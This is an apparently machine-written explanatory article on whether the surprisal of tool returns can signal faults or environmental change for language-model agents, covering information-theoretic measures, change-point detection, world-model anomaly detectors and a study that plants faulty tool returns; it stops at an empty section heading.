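# Surprisal of observations as a sign of change for language-model agents

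## What is the surprisal of an observation, and how is it computed?

Surprisal is a measure from information theory of how improbable an event was under the probabilities assigned beforehand. Psycholinguists have used it for years to study reading. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) recounts that a word's surprisal correlates in some studies with how long people take to read it, though researchers still argue about this. Large language models made surprisal easy to compute because they assign a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers now also run these models as agents, which call tools and read the results, so the model assigns probabilities to what it reads as well as what it writes. A very improbable tool reply might mean that something in the environment has changed or gone wrong, but it might also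 mean very little. Few people have directly tested surprisal as an alarm for agents, and much of the argument borrows from other fields.

### The agent loop

An agent here is a language model run in a loop in which it acts, reads the result and acts again. For example, when a customer asks an online shop's agent where a parcel is, the model writes a tool call, which is a short structured command. A program outside the model executes the call and adds the order record to the model's context, the running text from which the model works. That record is an observation, as are the customer's next message and the terminal output that a coding agent gets after running a command. Everything in the context before an observation is its prefix.

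*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Park et al., 2026) models an agent's interaction with its environment as a random process. At turn $i$, the agent draws an action $A_i$ from a distribution that depends on the environment's state and the previous observation. The environment then returns an observation $O_i$, drawn from a distribution that depends on the action and the updated state. The state has two parts: the log of the interaction so far, which the agent sees in full, and the system's database, which the agent sees only through its tools.

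There are two distributions over the order record. The shop's distribution reflects how often its orders really are delivered, delayed or lost, and the model's consists of the probabilities the model assigns to those outcomes. The shop's distribution is usually unknown, so the surprisal of an observation uses the model's.

### Surprisal and its relatives

A language model reads text as tokens, chunks that may be a whole word, part of a word, a digit or a bracket. After each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. If $x_t$ is the token that actually comes next and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, the surprisal of $x_t$ is

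$$S(x_t) = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Surprisal computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 nats, one at 0.99 has 0.01, one at 0.5 has 0.69, and one at 0.002 has 6.2. Each halving of the probability adds 0.69 nats.

In Katz's example, "Paris" should have low surprisal after "The capital of France is", and "Tokyo" should have high surprisal. He adds that "surprise" here refers to probabilities, not feelings.

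The surprisal of a string is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. This is because the probability of the string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the earlier ones, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. If a tokenizer splits "cancelled" into two tokens, the surprisal of the word is the sum of the two tokens' surprisals. Most of it usually comes from the first token, since the beginning of the word makes the rest easy to predict.

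Entropy is the surprisal that the model expects before it sees the token:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \ln p(v \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the next token is a block of three digits in a random order number, and the model rightly spreads its probability evenly over the thousand possibilities. The entropy is $\ln 1000$, about 6.9 nats, and whichever block turns up also has a surprisal of 6.9. Nothing odd has happened: the excess surprisal, which is surprisal minus entropy, is zero.

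Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal per token, $\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_t S(x_t)\right)$. One can read it as the number of equally likely options the model was choosing among, on average. A perplexity of 1 means the model assigned probability 1 to every token.

Cross-entropy is the average surprisal that actual text has under a model. If $q$ is the true distribution of the next token and $p$ the model's, then

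$$H(q,p) = -\sum_v q(v)\ln p(v) = H(q) + \sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}.$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Developers train language models by lowering the cross-entropy on large amounts of text. If 90% of a shop's orders are delivered and 10% cancelled, while the model gives "delivered" a probability of 0.90 and "cancelled" only 0.002, the status word has an average surprisal of 0.72 nats. Of this, 0.33 comes from the shop's own variability, which no model could remove, and 0.39 comes from the model's underestimate of how often orders are cancelled. The surprisal of a single "cancelled", 6.2 nats, does not show how much comes from each source.

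### Scoring during reading

Scoring an observation doesn't require a second run of the model, because the model has to process the observation anyway to write its next action. In that forward pass (one run of the input through the network), it can produce a next-token distribution at every position. Only the distribution after the last token is needed for writing, so serving software normally discards the others. Computing the surprisal requires keeping them and looking up, at each position, the probability of the token that actually followed. The distribution for the observation's first token is at the last token of the prefix.

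An observation's surprisal depends on the prefix, because the probabilities are conditional. For example, "cancelled" is improbable in the record of an order that shipped last week. If the agent cancelled the order one turn ago, "cancelled" is close to certain and "delivered" is improbable. The prefix also includes the earlier part of the same observation, so a long error message tends to be improbable at its start and much less so after the first few tokens. If the agent fetches a record twice and the record hasn't changed, the second copy will usually have lower surprisal, because the model can predict it from the first.

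### Who can get the numbers

An observation enters the model as input, so computing its surprisal requires software that returns log-probabilities (surprisal with the sign flipped) for input tokens. Their availability depends on who runs the model, and many interfaces return them only for output tokens, the ones the model writes.

For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, existing software can return the log-probabilities needed to compute surprisal. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving such models, returns them for output tokens through the `logprobs` setting and for input tokens through `prompt_logprobs`. A third setting, `prompt_logprob_start`, restricts scoring to positions from a chosen point onward, and vLLM can reuse its cached computation for everything before that point. This suits agents because the prefix may run to many thousands of tokens and only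 the newest observation needs a score. SGLang, another serving program, returns log-probabilities only for output tokens by default, but has a parameter that sets where in the prompt they should begin. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* documents a similar option for the company's inference software.

Hosted models may not return log-probabilities for prompt tokens. According to FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs*, log-probabilities of generated tokens are the OpenAI standard, while those of prompt tokens are a vLLM extension. OpenAI's older text-completion endpoint can echo the prompt back, but OpenAI's *Create completion* describes its log-probabilities as those of output tokens, with at most five alternatives at each position. The endpoint's documentation names only three models, all old, and *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a third-party list, gives September 28, 2026 as the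 shutdown date for all of them. On the newer chat endpoint, the supported parameters vary with the model, particularly among reasoning models, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*.

Anthropic's compatibility layer lets OpenAI's client library call Claude models, but it doesn't return log-probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists `logprobs` as ignored in requests and always empty in responses. The evidence for Google's Gemini models is weaker. According to a reply in Jiri_Podivin's forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, the OpenAI-compatible interface did not yet support log-probabilities, though that may have changed since.

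Oh and colleagues similarly say that most frontier models used on demanding agent benchmarks do not consistently expose even their output probabilities. The companies that host the models could compute surprisal internally. Outsiders who want to monitor a closed agent can have a second, open model read the same context and score the observations. Oh and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which an auxiliary model stands in for the environment. But the resulting score reflects the second model's expectations, which may differ from the agent's because either model may know things about the tool that the other does not.

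### One number for a whole observation

A tool return has many tokens, each with its own surprisal, so an alarm needs a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule matters more than one might expect.

In an order record of ten tokens, nine might be field names, punctuation and details that the model has already seen, each at probability 0.99, and the tenth might be the status word. If the status is "delivered", at probability 0.90, the mean surprisal of the record is about 0.02 nats. If it is "cancelled", at probability 0.002, the mean is about 0.63 nats, roughly thirty times higher, and perplexity rises from 1.02 to 1.88. In a record of 200 tokens, with the other 199 at 0.99, the same switch from "delivered" to "cancelled" raises the mean by only about 0.03 nats, from 0.011 to 0.041.

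| Record | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Highest ten-token window (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, "delivered" | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.11 | 0.020 |
| 10 tokens, "cancelled" | 6.31 | 0.631 | 6.21 | 0.631 |
| 200 tokens, "delivered" | 2.11 | 0.011 | 0.11 | 0.020 |
| 200 tokens, "cancelled" | 8.21 | 0.041 | 6.21 | 0.631 |

Length does not dilute the sum, because the switch adds 6.1 nats at either length. But the sum grows with length even when nothing happens. A 1,000-token log in which every token has probability 0.99 has a sum of about 10 nats, more than the short record with the cancelled order. A threshold on the sum would mostly flag long returns.

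In this example, the maximum token surprisal doesn't depend on length, and it always falls on the status word. But other rare tokens can also produce a high maximum. The three random digits from the order number, at 6.9 nats, would exceed "cancelled" at 6.2, and longer returns are likely to contain more such tokens. The maximum can also miss a problem spread over many tokens. Ten tokens in a row at probability 0.2 have a surprisal of 1.6 nats each, so the maximum is only 1.6, although the passage as a whole is far less probable than the cancelled record.

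A windowed score slides a short window along the text, takes the mean over the tokens at each position and keeps the highest value. With a window of ten tokens, the 200-token record gets the same score as the short one, and the spread-out passage scores 1.6, well above the cancelled record's 0.63. However, someone has to choose the window length, and a random order number will still produce a high score.

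Dilution is also a problem when scoring the text an agent writes. In *TRACER*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that function words and structure dilute the signal in an average over all tokens. Their score keeps only tokens below a chosen probability, removes common function words and purely numeric tokens, and averages the rest. On the order record, with a cutoff of 0.95, this would keep only the status word and give 0.11 or 6.2 nats however long the record is. It would also discard every number, so a refund of 4,000 where the model expected 40 would not affect the score. That may be tolerable for conversation but looks like a serious gap for tool returns. To score a whole run, Tayebati and colleagues average the worst few steps and combine that average with the score of the single worst step, on the theory that a few episodes decide whether a run fails.

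### Reading and writing

TRACER computes surprisal only on text that the agent or the simulated customer writes. For tool returns, it instead compares the meaning of the action with the meaning of the reply. This is typical of work on uncertainty in language models, most of which studies how sure the model is of its own answer. The surprisal of an observation is easy to confuse with that.

When Oh and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, the total for a run is the uncertainty of the opening request plus, for every turn, separate terms for the action and the observation. Most existing methods drop the observation terms, and in the single-question setting they keep only the uncertainty of the answer given the question. An agent can be very sure of its next action after reading something improbable, or unsure what to do after a reply it predicted word for word.

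The two also differ in where the text comes from. When a model writes, it samples from its own distribution, so the surprisal of its text at least describes the process that produced it. An observation comes from somewhere else. Oh and colleagues tested how much this matters on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles service requests from a customer played by another language model. They computed the average surprisal of the customer's messages under the model that had written them and under the agent's model, and the two sets of scores differed markedly. They conjecture that tool returns might show a gap too.

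Even the surprisal of an agent's own output is a weak signal of failure. In the same pilot study, Oh and colleagues used its average to predict which runs would fail, for two models in two service domains. The AUROC, which is the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, was between 0.47 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. These results are little evidence about observations either way, but they are a reason not to assume that token probabilities will separate successful runs from failed ones. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that neither the mean surprisal of a text nor its entropy is a probability of being correct, unless it has been calibrated against outcomes.

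### Four kinds of event

What the surprisal of an observation should catch depends on the cause of the tool return. There are at least four possible causes, and they call for different responses.

The simplest case is a failed call, where the tool times out or returns an error message or an empty result instead of a record. The returned text often looks unlike a normal result, so the model should assign it a low probability, unless the tool fails so often that the model predicts failure. The sensible response is to retry or use another tool.

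A false but well-formed value has the right format but the wrong content, such as "delivered" for a parcel that the courier lost. The agent should doubt this value and check it against another source. But surprisal measures how unexpected the text is to the model, not whether it is true. If the model expected "delivered", the false record scores 0.11 nats, the same as a true one.

When the environment's rules change, the tool still works and its returns are accurate. For example, the shop may have started to cancel unpaid orders after a day, or the price field may have switched from euros to cents. Retrying will not help, because the next return will also follow the new rule. The agent has to revise its beliefs about the environment and perhaps its plan.

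Harmless variation is anything improbable that needs no special response, such as random identifiers, timestamps, fields in a new order, or a customer who changed her mind and cancelled.

A surprisal of 6.2 nats on "cancelled" is consistent with several explanations. The customer may have changed her mind, the database may be corrupt, or the shop may have a new policy, and the word and its probability are the same in each case.

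## When is an improbable observation evidence of change rather than noise?

The 6.2 nats on "cancelled" measure how poorly the record fits the model's expectations. Judging whether the shop has changed also requires estimating how probable the word would be if it had. Neuroscientists who study how people and animals respond to surprise have worked out how to combine the two probabilities. Machine-learning researchers have tested related detectors on video games, simulated robots and a real drone. None of them worked with language-model agents, so any conclusion about tool returns is an inference.

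### Three definitions of surprise

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions of surprise within a single framework and sorts them by what they measure: a failed prediction, a change in the environment, a mismatch corrected for the observer's confidence, or the information gained. Three of these definitions are enough to explain the difference between noise and change.

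Shannon surprise is another name for surprisal. If 1% of an agent's database lookups have failed and the agent expects that rate to continue, the next failure has a Shannon surprise of 4.6 nats.

Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes the observer's belief, where a belief is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity, such as the lookup's true failure rate. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief before the observation and the belief after it. Suppose the agent's belief about the failure rate is a beta distribution, the usual choice for an unknown rate, and is equivalent to having seen one failure in 100 calls. Another failure then has a Bayesian surprise of 0.57 nats. With 10 failures in 1,000 calls, the Bayesian surprise is 0.05 nats, and with 100 failures in 10,000 calls it is 0.005. The surprisal is 4.6 nats in all three cases.

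*Mutual Information Surprise* (2026) criticises Bayesian surprise on the grounds that an observer's belief becomes more "stubborn" as data accumulates, making a rare but important event easier to overlook. That is a bad property for an alarm, since an agent would react least when a tool it had relied on for months broke.

Bayes factor surprise compares two explanations of the same observation. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, define it as

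$$S_{BF}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{change})}{P(y \mid \text{no change})}.$$

The denominator comes from the agent's current belief and the numerator from its prior belief, which is what it would expect if it discarded everything it had learned about this environment.

Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that Shannon surprise and Bayes factor surprise can move in opposite directions. Suppose the agent expects a lookup to fail 1% of the time if nothing has changed, and thinks there is a 1% chance that something has. If a changed lookup would fail half the time, a failure has a Shannon surprise of 4.2 nats and a Bayes factor of 50. If a changed lookup would fail only 0.1% of the time, the Shannon surprise rises to 4.6 nats while the Bayes factor falls to 0.1, so the failure is evidence against a change. The Shannon surprise is lower in the first case because a possible change makes failure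 more likely overall.

The two measures rank observations in the same order if every observation is equally probable under the prior belief. Tool returns don't meet this condition, because when a tool breaks, a timeout message becomes far more probable than any particular random string.

Of the three measures, only Shannon surprise can be computed directly from a language model's forward pass. Bayesian surprise requires an explicit distribution over what the environment might be like, which the model's next-token probabilities don't contain. The Bayes factor requires a second probability for the same text, calculated on the assumption that something has changed.

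### The probability of a change

Liakoni and colleagues start from a simple model of an environment with hidden parameters, such as the lookup's failure rate. At each step, with a small probability $p_c$, the environment changes and its parameters are redrawn from the prior distribution, independently of their old values. Otherwise the parameters stay the same. Each observation depends only on the current parameters and chance.

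Before the agent sees the next observation, the odds of a change are $m = p_c/(1-p_c)$. By Bayes' rule, the observation multiplies those odds by its Bayes factor $S$, giving $mS$. Converting the odds back into a probability gives

$$\gamma = \frac{mS}{1+mS}.$$

Liakoni and colleagues call $\gamma$ the adaptation rate because it also sets how much the agent should forget. They prove that, in this model, the correct new belief is always a weighted average:

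$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\gamma)\,\pi_{\text{integration}} + \gamma\,\pi_{\text{reset}}.$$

The integration term updates the current belief with the observation as one more data point from the same environment. The reset term drops the history and forms a new belief from the prior and this one observation. After a failed lookup, integration raises the estimated failure rate slightly above 1%, while a reset means the agent no longer relies on the tool's good record.

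If a lookup fails 1% of the time under the current belief and would fail 50% of the time after a change, a failure has a Bayes factor of $S = 0.5/0.01 = 50$. With a prior change probability of $p_c = 0.01$, the prior odds $m$ are about 0.0101. One failure raises the odds of a change to $mS \approx 0.505$ and its probability to $\gamma \approx 0.34$, so no change is still about twice as likely. If the next call also fails, the odds rise to about 25 to 1 and the probability of a change to 0.96. If the next call succeeds instead, the probability drops to 0.20, and six straight successes after the failure bring it below 1%.

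The answer depends heavily on how often the environment changes:

| Chance of a change at each step | Probability of change after one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.996 |

The two-failure figures assume that a changed lookup fails exactly half the time and that nothing else changes between the calls. These assumptions have little effect on the figures. For example, if the agent considered every failure rate equally likely after a change, the 0.96 would become 0.97.

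The calculation's assumption that ordinary failures are independent matters much more. Real failures often come in bursts, such as when a server is overloaded for a few seconds. If an immediate retry also fails after half of all ordinary failures, a second failure is as probable without a lasting change as with one, so its Bayes factor is 1 and the probability stays at 0.34. A retry ten minutes later would give better evidence than an immediate one.

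Suppose an ordinary record contains a random eight-digit hexadecimal ID. There are $16^8$ possible IDs, about 4.3 billion, so whichever one appears has a surprisal of about 22 nats, nearly five times that of the failed lookup. But the ID would be just as random after a change. Its Bayes factor is therefore 1 and $\gamma$ equals $p_c$, or 1%, so the agent has learned nothing about whether the environment has changed.

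Modirshanechi and colleagues show that the logarithm of the Bayes factor is a difference between two surprisals, one under the current belief and one under the prior belief:

$$\ln S_{BF}(y) = -\ln P(y \mid \text{no change}) - \bigl(-\ln P(y \mid \text{change})\bigr).$$

For the failed lookup, this is $4.61 - 0.69 = 3.91$ nats, which is $\ln 50$. For the random ID, it is $22.2 - 22.2 = 0$.

Surprisal can't be negative, so the logarithm of the Bayes factor for change can't exceed the observation's surprisal under the current belief. An observation that the agent predicted well therefore can't be strong evidence of change on its own. For example, if the agent gave "delivered" a probability of 0.90, a false "delivered" for a lost parcel has a Bayes factor of at most about 1.1, whatever went wrong in the courier's database. An observation with high surprisal may be strong evidence of change,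 or it may be noise, such as a random ID.

In practice, the hard part is estimating how probable the observation would be if something had changed. *Mutual Information Surprise* objects that the Bayes factor depends heavily on the prior, which is difficult and subjective to choose. If a changed lookup failed 2% of the time instead of 50%, one failure would put the probability of a change at only 0.02. Developers who know how their tools tend to break could write down the likely failures in advance. They could also approximate the Bayes factor by comparing the probabilities of the same text under two models or in two contexts. Unforeseen changes are harder to handle because a prior broad enough to cover them spreads its probability over an enormous number of possible strings, so each string gets very little and the Bayes factor stays low.

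### Randomness that no model can predict

The random ID is an example of a problem that reinforcement-learning researchers met when they tried to build curiosity into their systems. Reinforcement learning trains a system through rewards, but many environments give rewards so rarely that the system needs another reason to explore. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber's original 1991 formulation of curiosity rewarded the system directly for its prediction errors. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version in which the reward is the surprisal of the next state, given the current state and action.

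A system rewarded for surprisal can get stuck in front of a television that shows random pictures, because it never learns to predict the next one. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this "noisy TV" problem by placing a TV in a simulated maze. The TV switched channels at random when the system took an action. The paper concludes that randomness is a real problem for this kind of curiosity. It explains that even with a perfect model of the environment, the average reward equals the entropy of what happens next, so the system seeks out whatever is most random. A poor model or a partial view of the environment can have the same effect. An agent that sees a database only through its tools has a partial view, so much of what it reads will be unpredictable to it even if nothing in the database is random.

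*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) gives an example where the lowest possible prediction error can be calculated exactly. In half of a 30-by-30 grid, every visit shows a fresh random pattern of 200 black or white pixels. The best possible prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which leaves an error of $\sqrt{200} \times 0.5 \approx 7.07$ however long training lasts. A perfect model's surprisal would be $200 \ln 2$, about 139 nats, on every visit to that half.

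For a perfect model, this kind of noise has zero excess surprisal, as the random order number did, but excess surprisal still can't distinguish a rare event from a change that makes that event common. If a lookup normally fails 1% of the time, its outcome has an entropy of only 0.06 nats, so a failure has an excess surprisal of about 4.5 nats whether the tool has broken or this is one of the usual failures.

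One early remedy for the noisy TV problem was to reward a fall in prediction error over time, and the idea carries over well to agents. If the shop starts to cancel unpaid orders after a day, the first few cancellations will surprise the model, but later ones should surprise it less because the earlier ones are in its context. The hundredth random ID, however, will be as improbable as the first. The agent needs several observations to tell the two cases apart.

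Another remedy was to ignore anything that the system's actions can't affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* recounts that this failed when researchers gave the system a remote control, because its own actions then caused the random pictures. Tool calls create a similar problem, because the agent causes the new timestamp and request number that each call produces.

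*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) trains a network on every observation the system sees, to match the output of a second network with fixed random weights rather than to predict what happens next. The error should be high for observations unlike those in training, so it measures unfamiliarity, which is separate from both randomness and change.

### Adding up evidence over several steps

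Suppose an alarm goes off on 1% of normal observations. If the observations are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 50-step episode where nothing changes is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. To limit false alarms to 1% of such episodes, the alarm can go off on only about one normal observation in 5,000. The problem is worse for an alarm on individual tokens, which at a 1% rate per token would flag about 87% of normal 200-token returns.

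False alarms matter most when changes are rare. If 20 out of 1,000 episodes contain a change, and the alarm catches all of them but also flags about 387 of the 980 clean episodes, only about one flagged episode in 20 contains a change.

A better method is to add up evidence over several observations. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a procedure that E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total $g$, adds the logarithm of each observation's likelihood ratio and never lets the total fall below zero:

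$$g_t = \max\left(0,\; g_{t-1} + \ln \frac{P(y_t \mid \text{change})}{P(y_t \mid \text{no change})}\right).$$

The test raises an alarm when $g$ passes a chosen threshold. In the lookup example, each failure adds 3.91 and each success subtracts 0.68. With a threshold of 5, one failure does not set off the alarm, and six successes cancel it. Two failures set off the alarm if no more than four successes come between them. In a clean 50-step episode, this happens about 2% of the time, compared with 39% for an alarm on every failure. The drawback is a delay, since the alarm takes about four calls to go off once the lookup has broken and fails half the time.

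CUSUM requires knowing in advance what a change would look like. Bayesian online change-point detection instead keeps a probability for every possible time since the last change, with a separate belief about the environment for each. Each new observation raises the probability of the times whose beliefs predicted it well. Liakoni and colleagues note that the exact version, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay published in 2007, needs more memory and computation with every step. Their approximations keep both fixed, and in simulations they did about as well as more computationally demanding algorithms.

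Both methods work on a sequence of probabilities for the same kind of event, but an agent's observations vary in kind. An agent might read a directory listing, then a stack trace, then an order record, each with its own normal level of surprisal. It may also call a given tool only two or three times in a run, which leaves few probabilities to add up.

### Detectors built on world models

The closest precedents for a surprisal alarm come from reinforcement-learning systems with world models, which are neural networks that learn to predict what an environment will do next from its current state and an action. These models predict screen images or physical measurements, not text, and each trains on one environment until its predictions there are accurate. A language model can predict a far wider range of things, but its training data may not have included the particular tool the agent is using.

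Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, used DreamerV3, a method that trains a controller together with a world model. Developers usually discard the world model after training, but Domberg and Schildbach kept it running to predict the next 16 steps and compared the predictions with what happened.

In one test, gravity increased by 50% partway through a simulated walking task. The walker fell to its knees and kept tripping, and the prediction error rose with every fall. In another, the gear ratio in the elbow of a simulated robot arm tripled while the arm was holding up a ball, and the error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. But the error had peaked at about 1.5 earlier in the same run, while the arm was picking up the ball normally. A fixed threshold low enough to detect the elbow change would also have flagged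 the normal pickup.

In another experiment, researchers hit a real drone with a broomstick in mid-flight. The error peaked, then returned to its earlier level once the drone had steadied itself. The blow didn't change how the drone flew afterwards, so the size of a single peak doesn't distinguish a passing disturbance from a lasting change. Whether the error stays high is more informative.

In Domberg and Schildbach's experiments, some changes didn't stand out from noise in the average error but often showed up in individual measurements. Similarly, averaging over a long record hides a single word such as "cancelled". Domberg and Schildbach also warn that a prediction error doesn't show what caused it or whether it matters. They present individual runs without false-alarm rates, so their results show that the signal exists but not how reliable an alarm based on it would be.

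Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, did measure false alarms. They wanted a detector without a tuned threshold, because tuning one requires some idea of the changes to come. Their main world model, DreamerV2, builds an internal description of the current screen from two sources: the screen itself and a summary of the history. It can also produce a description from either source alone, or from neither. Let $D(\cdot)$ be the divergence between the full description and one built only from the source in brackets. The detector flags a step when

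$$D(\text{history}) > D(\text{nothing}) - D(\text{screen}).$$

The left side is the Bayesian surprise of the new screen. In a familiar environment, the model predicts the screen much better with its history than with an empty one, so the left side is small. When the history leads to wrong predictions, for instance because lava has appeared in a maze that had none, the left side grows and the inequality holds. Comparing predictions with and without the history is a little like the Bayes factor's comparison with the prior belief.

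Zollicoffer and colleagues trained systems on unmodified Atari games, a grid world and simulated robots, then switched to modified versions and recorded 300 episodes in each. Their detector's false-positive rate on the unmodified environments was at most 1%. The rate for RIQN, a rival detector that applies CUSUM to the errors of several prediction models, averaged 31% on the Atari games and 27.5% on the simulated robots.

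Detection speed varied widely. The new detector caught invisible cars in the game *Freeway* immediately, but took 53 steps on average to notice a one-armed fighter in *Boxing*. It took 90 to 113 steps to notice altered damping in a simulated four-legged robot, and its scores there separated changed from normal steps no better than chance. RIQN was faster on many of the robot tasks, though its false-positive rate reached 68% on one. The researchers tried a transformer, the architecture that most language models use, as the world model in only one game. False positives there stayed at 1% or below, but detection took 3 to 13 steps for changes that DreamerV2 had caught immediately.

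These are good results, but the main experiments didn't test whether the detector can tell change from noise. Every modified episode contained a lasting change, and the unmodified ones contained no injected glitches. Zollicoffer and colleagues define a novelty as a permanent shift, as opposed to a one-off error, yet the detector scores one step at a time.

The detector also flagged things that were normal but unfamiliar. In the grid world, a system that always crossed the map from left to right had hardly ever seen the back of a door, so the detector reported a novelty when one came into view. Accuracy was 0.49, and it rose to 0.91 after the researchers trained the system from both sides of the map. A language-model agent could make the same mistake with a tool whose output format was rare in its training data.

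In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, a later paper from the same group, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues treated high surprise as a sign of noise rather than change. They added noise such as glare and blocked views to the sensors of simulated vehicles and robots, and found that Bayesian surprise rose with the amount of noise. They then had the system drop whichever sensors made the surprise high. Performance held up better than with the comparison methods, though at least one sensor always remained intact. If the world itself had changed, the same rule could discard the sensors that detected the change. An agent can sometimes tell noise from change by checking an independent source. If the order database says "cancelled" but the payment system shows no refund, the database is more likely to be at fault. If both agree, the order probably was cancelled.

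Slow changes are harder to detect than sudden ones. In the preprint *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) trained controllers for four simulated robots and gave each a world model. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a gradually growing error to the robot's velocity readings. Three kinds of detector monitored the world model's prediction error over 80 episodes per condition. The detection rate rose sharply from about 0% to about 100% around a threshold drift speed, below which the detectors did not distinguish the drift from normal variation. Larger world models predicted better but did not make slower drift detectable, because the detectors measured the error relative to its normal spread.

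Hong also reports that every detector missed an error that swung back and forth instead of growing. Hong attributes this to positive and negative deviations cancelling out, but the prediction error is squared, so they can't cancel. Size may explain part of the difference. By the end of an episode, the growing error was up to 700 times its starting rate, while the swinging one never exceeded its fixed amplitude. The missed detections are also hard to reconcile with the results for one of the robots, Walker2d, where the detectors fired in 12–44% of episodes with almost no drift.

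CUSUM also did badly in this study, raising false alarms in more than 95% of episodes without drift. Hong attributes this to CUSUM's assumption that the normal level of prediction error is stable, when it shifts as the robot moves. The normal level of surprisal probably shifts even more across an agent's mixed observations, so a CUSUM on raw surprisal would need a separate baseline for each tool, and perhaps for each kind of output a tool returns.

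One of the robots, a one-legged machine called Hopper, often fell over before any detector fired. At one drift rate, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper is unusually fragile and fell in about half of the episodes even with almost no drift. A language-model agent could similarly take an irreversible action, such as issuing a refund, before there is enough evidence to detect a change.

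## Does the surprisal of a tool return reveal that the return is faulty?

The detectors in those experiments predicted game screens and robot movements. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on text that a tool returns to a language-model agent, in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*. They replaced one true return with a faulty one in the middle of customer-service tasks and measured how the model's probabilities changed. Error messages raised the surprisal every time. A false payment identifier stood out only when the true one was already in the context, and a false order status did not reliably stand out.

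Earlier studies of noisy tools tracked the entropy of the agent's reasoning at each step and found that noise raised it from about the middle of an episode. Xu and colleagues object that this rise shows that something went wrong but not what. They looked for scores that could distinguish a failed call from a false value as soon as the return arrives, because the two need different remedies.

### Two scores for one return

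The tests used the retail tasks of τ²-bench, in which the agent serves an online shop's customers using 16 tools. The model was Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion parameters, which is small for an agent in 2026.

Xu and colleagues scored each return under two contexts. The context $c_0$ contains only the tool's schema, which is the formal description of the tool. The context $c_1$ adds the prefix: the shop's policy, the customer's messages, and every earlier call and return. For a return $x$ with $|x|$ tokens, each score is the mean surprisal per token, and $G$ is the gap between them:

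$$S_k(x) = -\frac{1}{|x|}\ln P(x \mid c_k), \qquad G(x) = S_1(x) - S_0(x).$$

$S_1$ is the ordinary surprisal of an observation, averaged over its tokens. $S_0$ measures how odd the text would be as a return from this tool if the model knew nothing about the customer. The conversation already contains names, order numbers and complaints, which normally make a return easier to predict, so $G$ should be negative, and it was for all 53 true returns. The conversation should help less in predicting a return that conflicts with it, which moves $G$ up towards zero. An error message should raise $S_0$, because it doesn't look like an order record.

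Multiplying $G$ by the length of the return gives the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

$$|x|\,G(x) = \ln \frac{P(x \mid c_0)}{P(x \mid c_1)}.$$

This has the same form as the logarithm of the Bayes factor surprise, with the full prefix as the current belief and the bare schema as the prior belief. Nobody has to specify in advance how a tool might break. However, a schema describes a working tool, so an error message can be improbable under both contexts. $G$ may then barely move even though the return is plainly faulty, so a detector needs $S_0$ as well.

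### Three planted faults

Xu and colleagues replayed the benchmark's reference actions for each task against the real database. They planted the fault in the first order-details request after the opening action, altering only the returned text. The database and the other tools still gave correct information, so an agent could have caught a false value by checking.

For a failed call, they replaced the whole record with the error string that the environment produces. For a false status, they changed the order's status to another of the shop's seven legal values, such as "pending" for an order that had already arrived. The status matters because the shop's policy allows different actions at different stages of an order. For a false payment identifier, they substituted a correctly formatted one that did not belong to the customer.

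The two false values conflict with the prefix in different ways. The true payment identifier often appears word for word earlier in the prefix, for instance in the customer's profile. The true status usually doesn't, so the model has to infer it from the customer's own description of the order.

Of the benchmark's 114 tasks, 53 met the conditions for the test, such as having a suitable call with at least one action after it. Some records lacked a field to falsify, which left 46 tasks with a false status and 37 with a false payment identifier. Xu and colleagues compared every faulty return with the true return at the same point in the task and counted how often each score rose.

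| Fault | $S_0$ rose | $G$ rose | $G$ rose on the next return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed call | 53 of 53 | 45 of 53 | 51 of 51 |
| False status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 22 of 45 |
| False payment identifier | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 | 18 of 37 |

### What the scores caught

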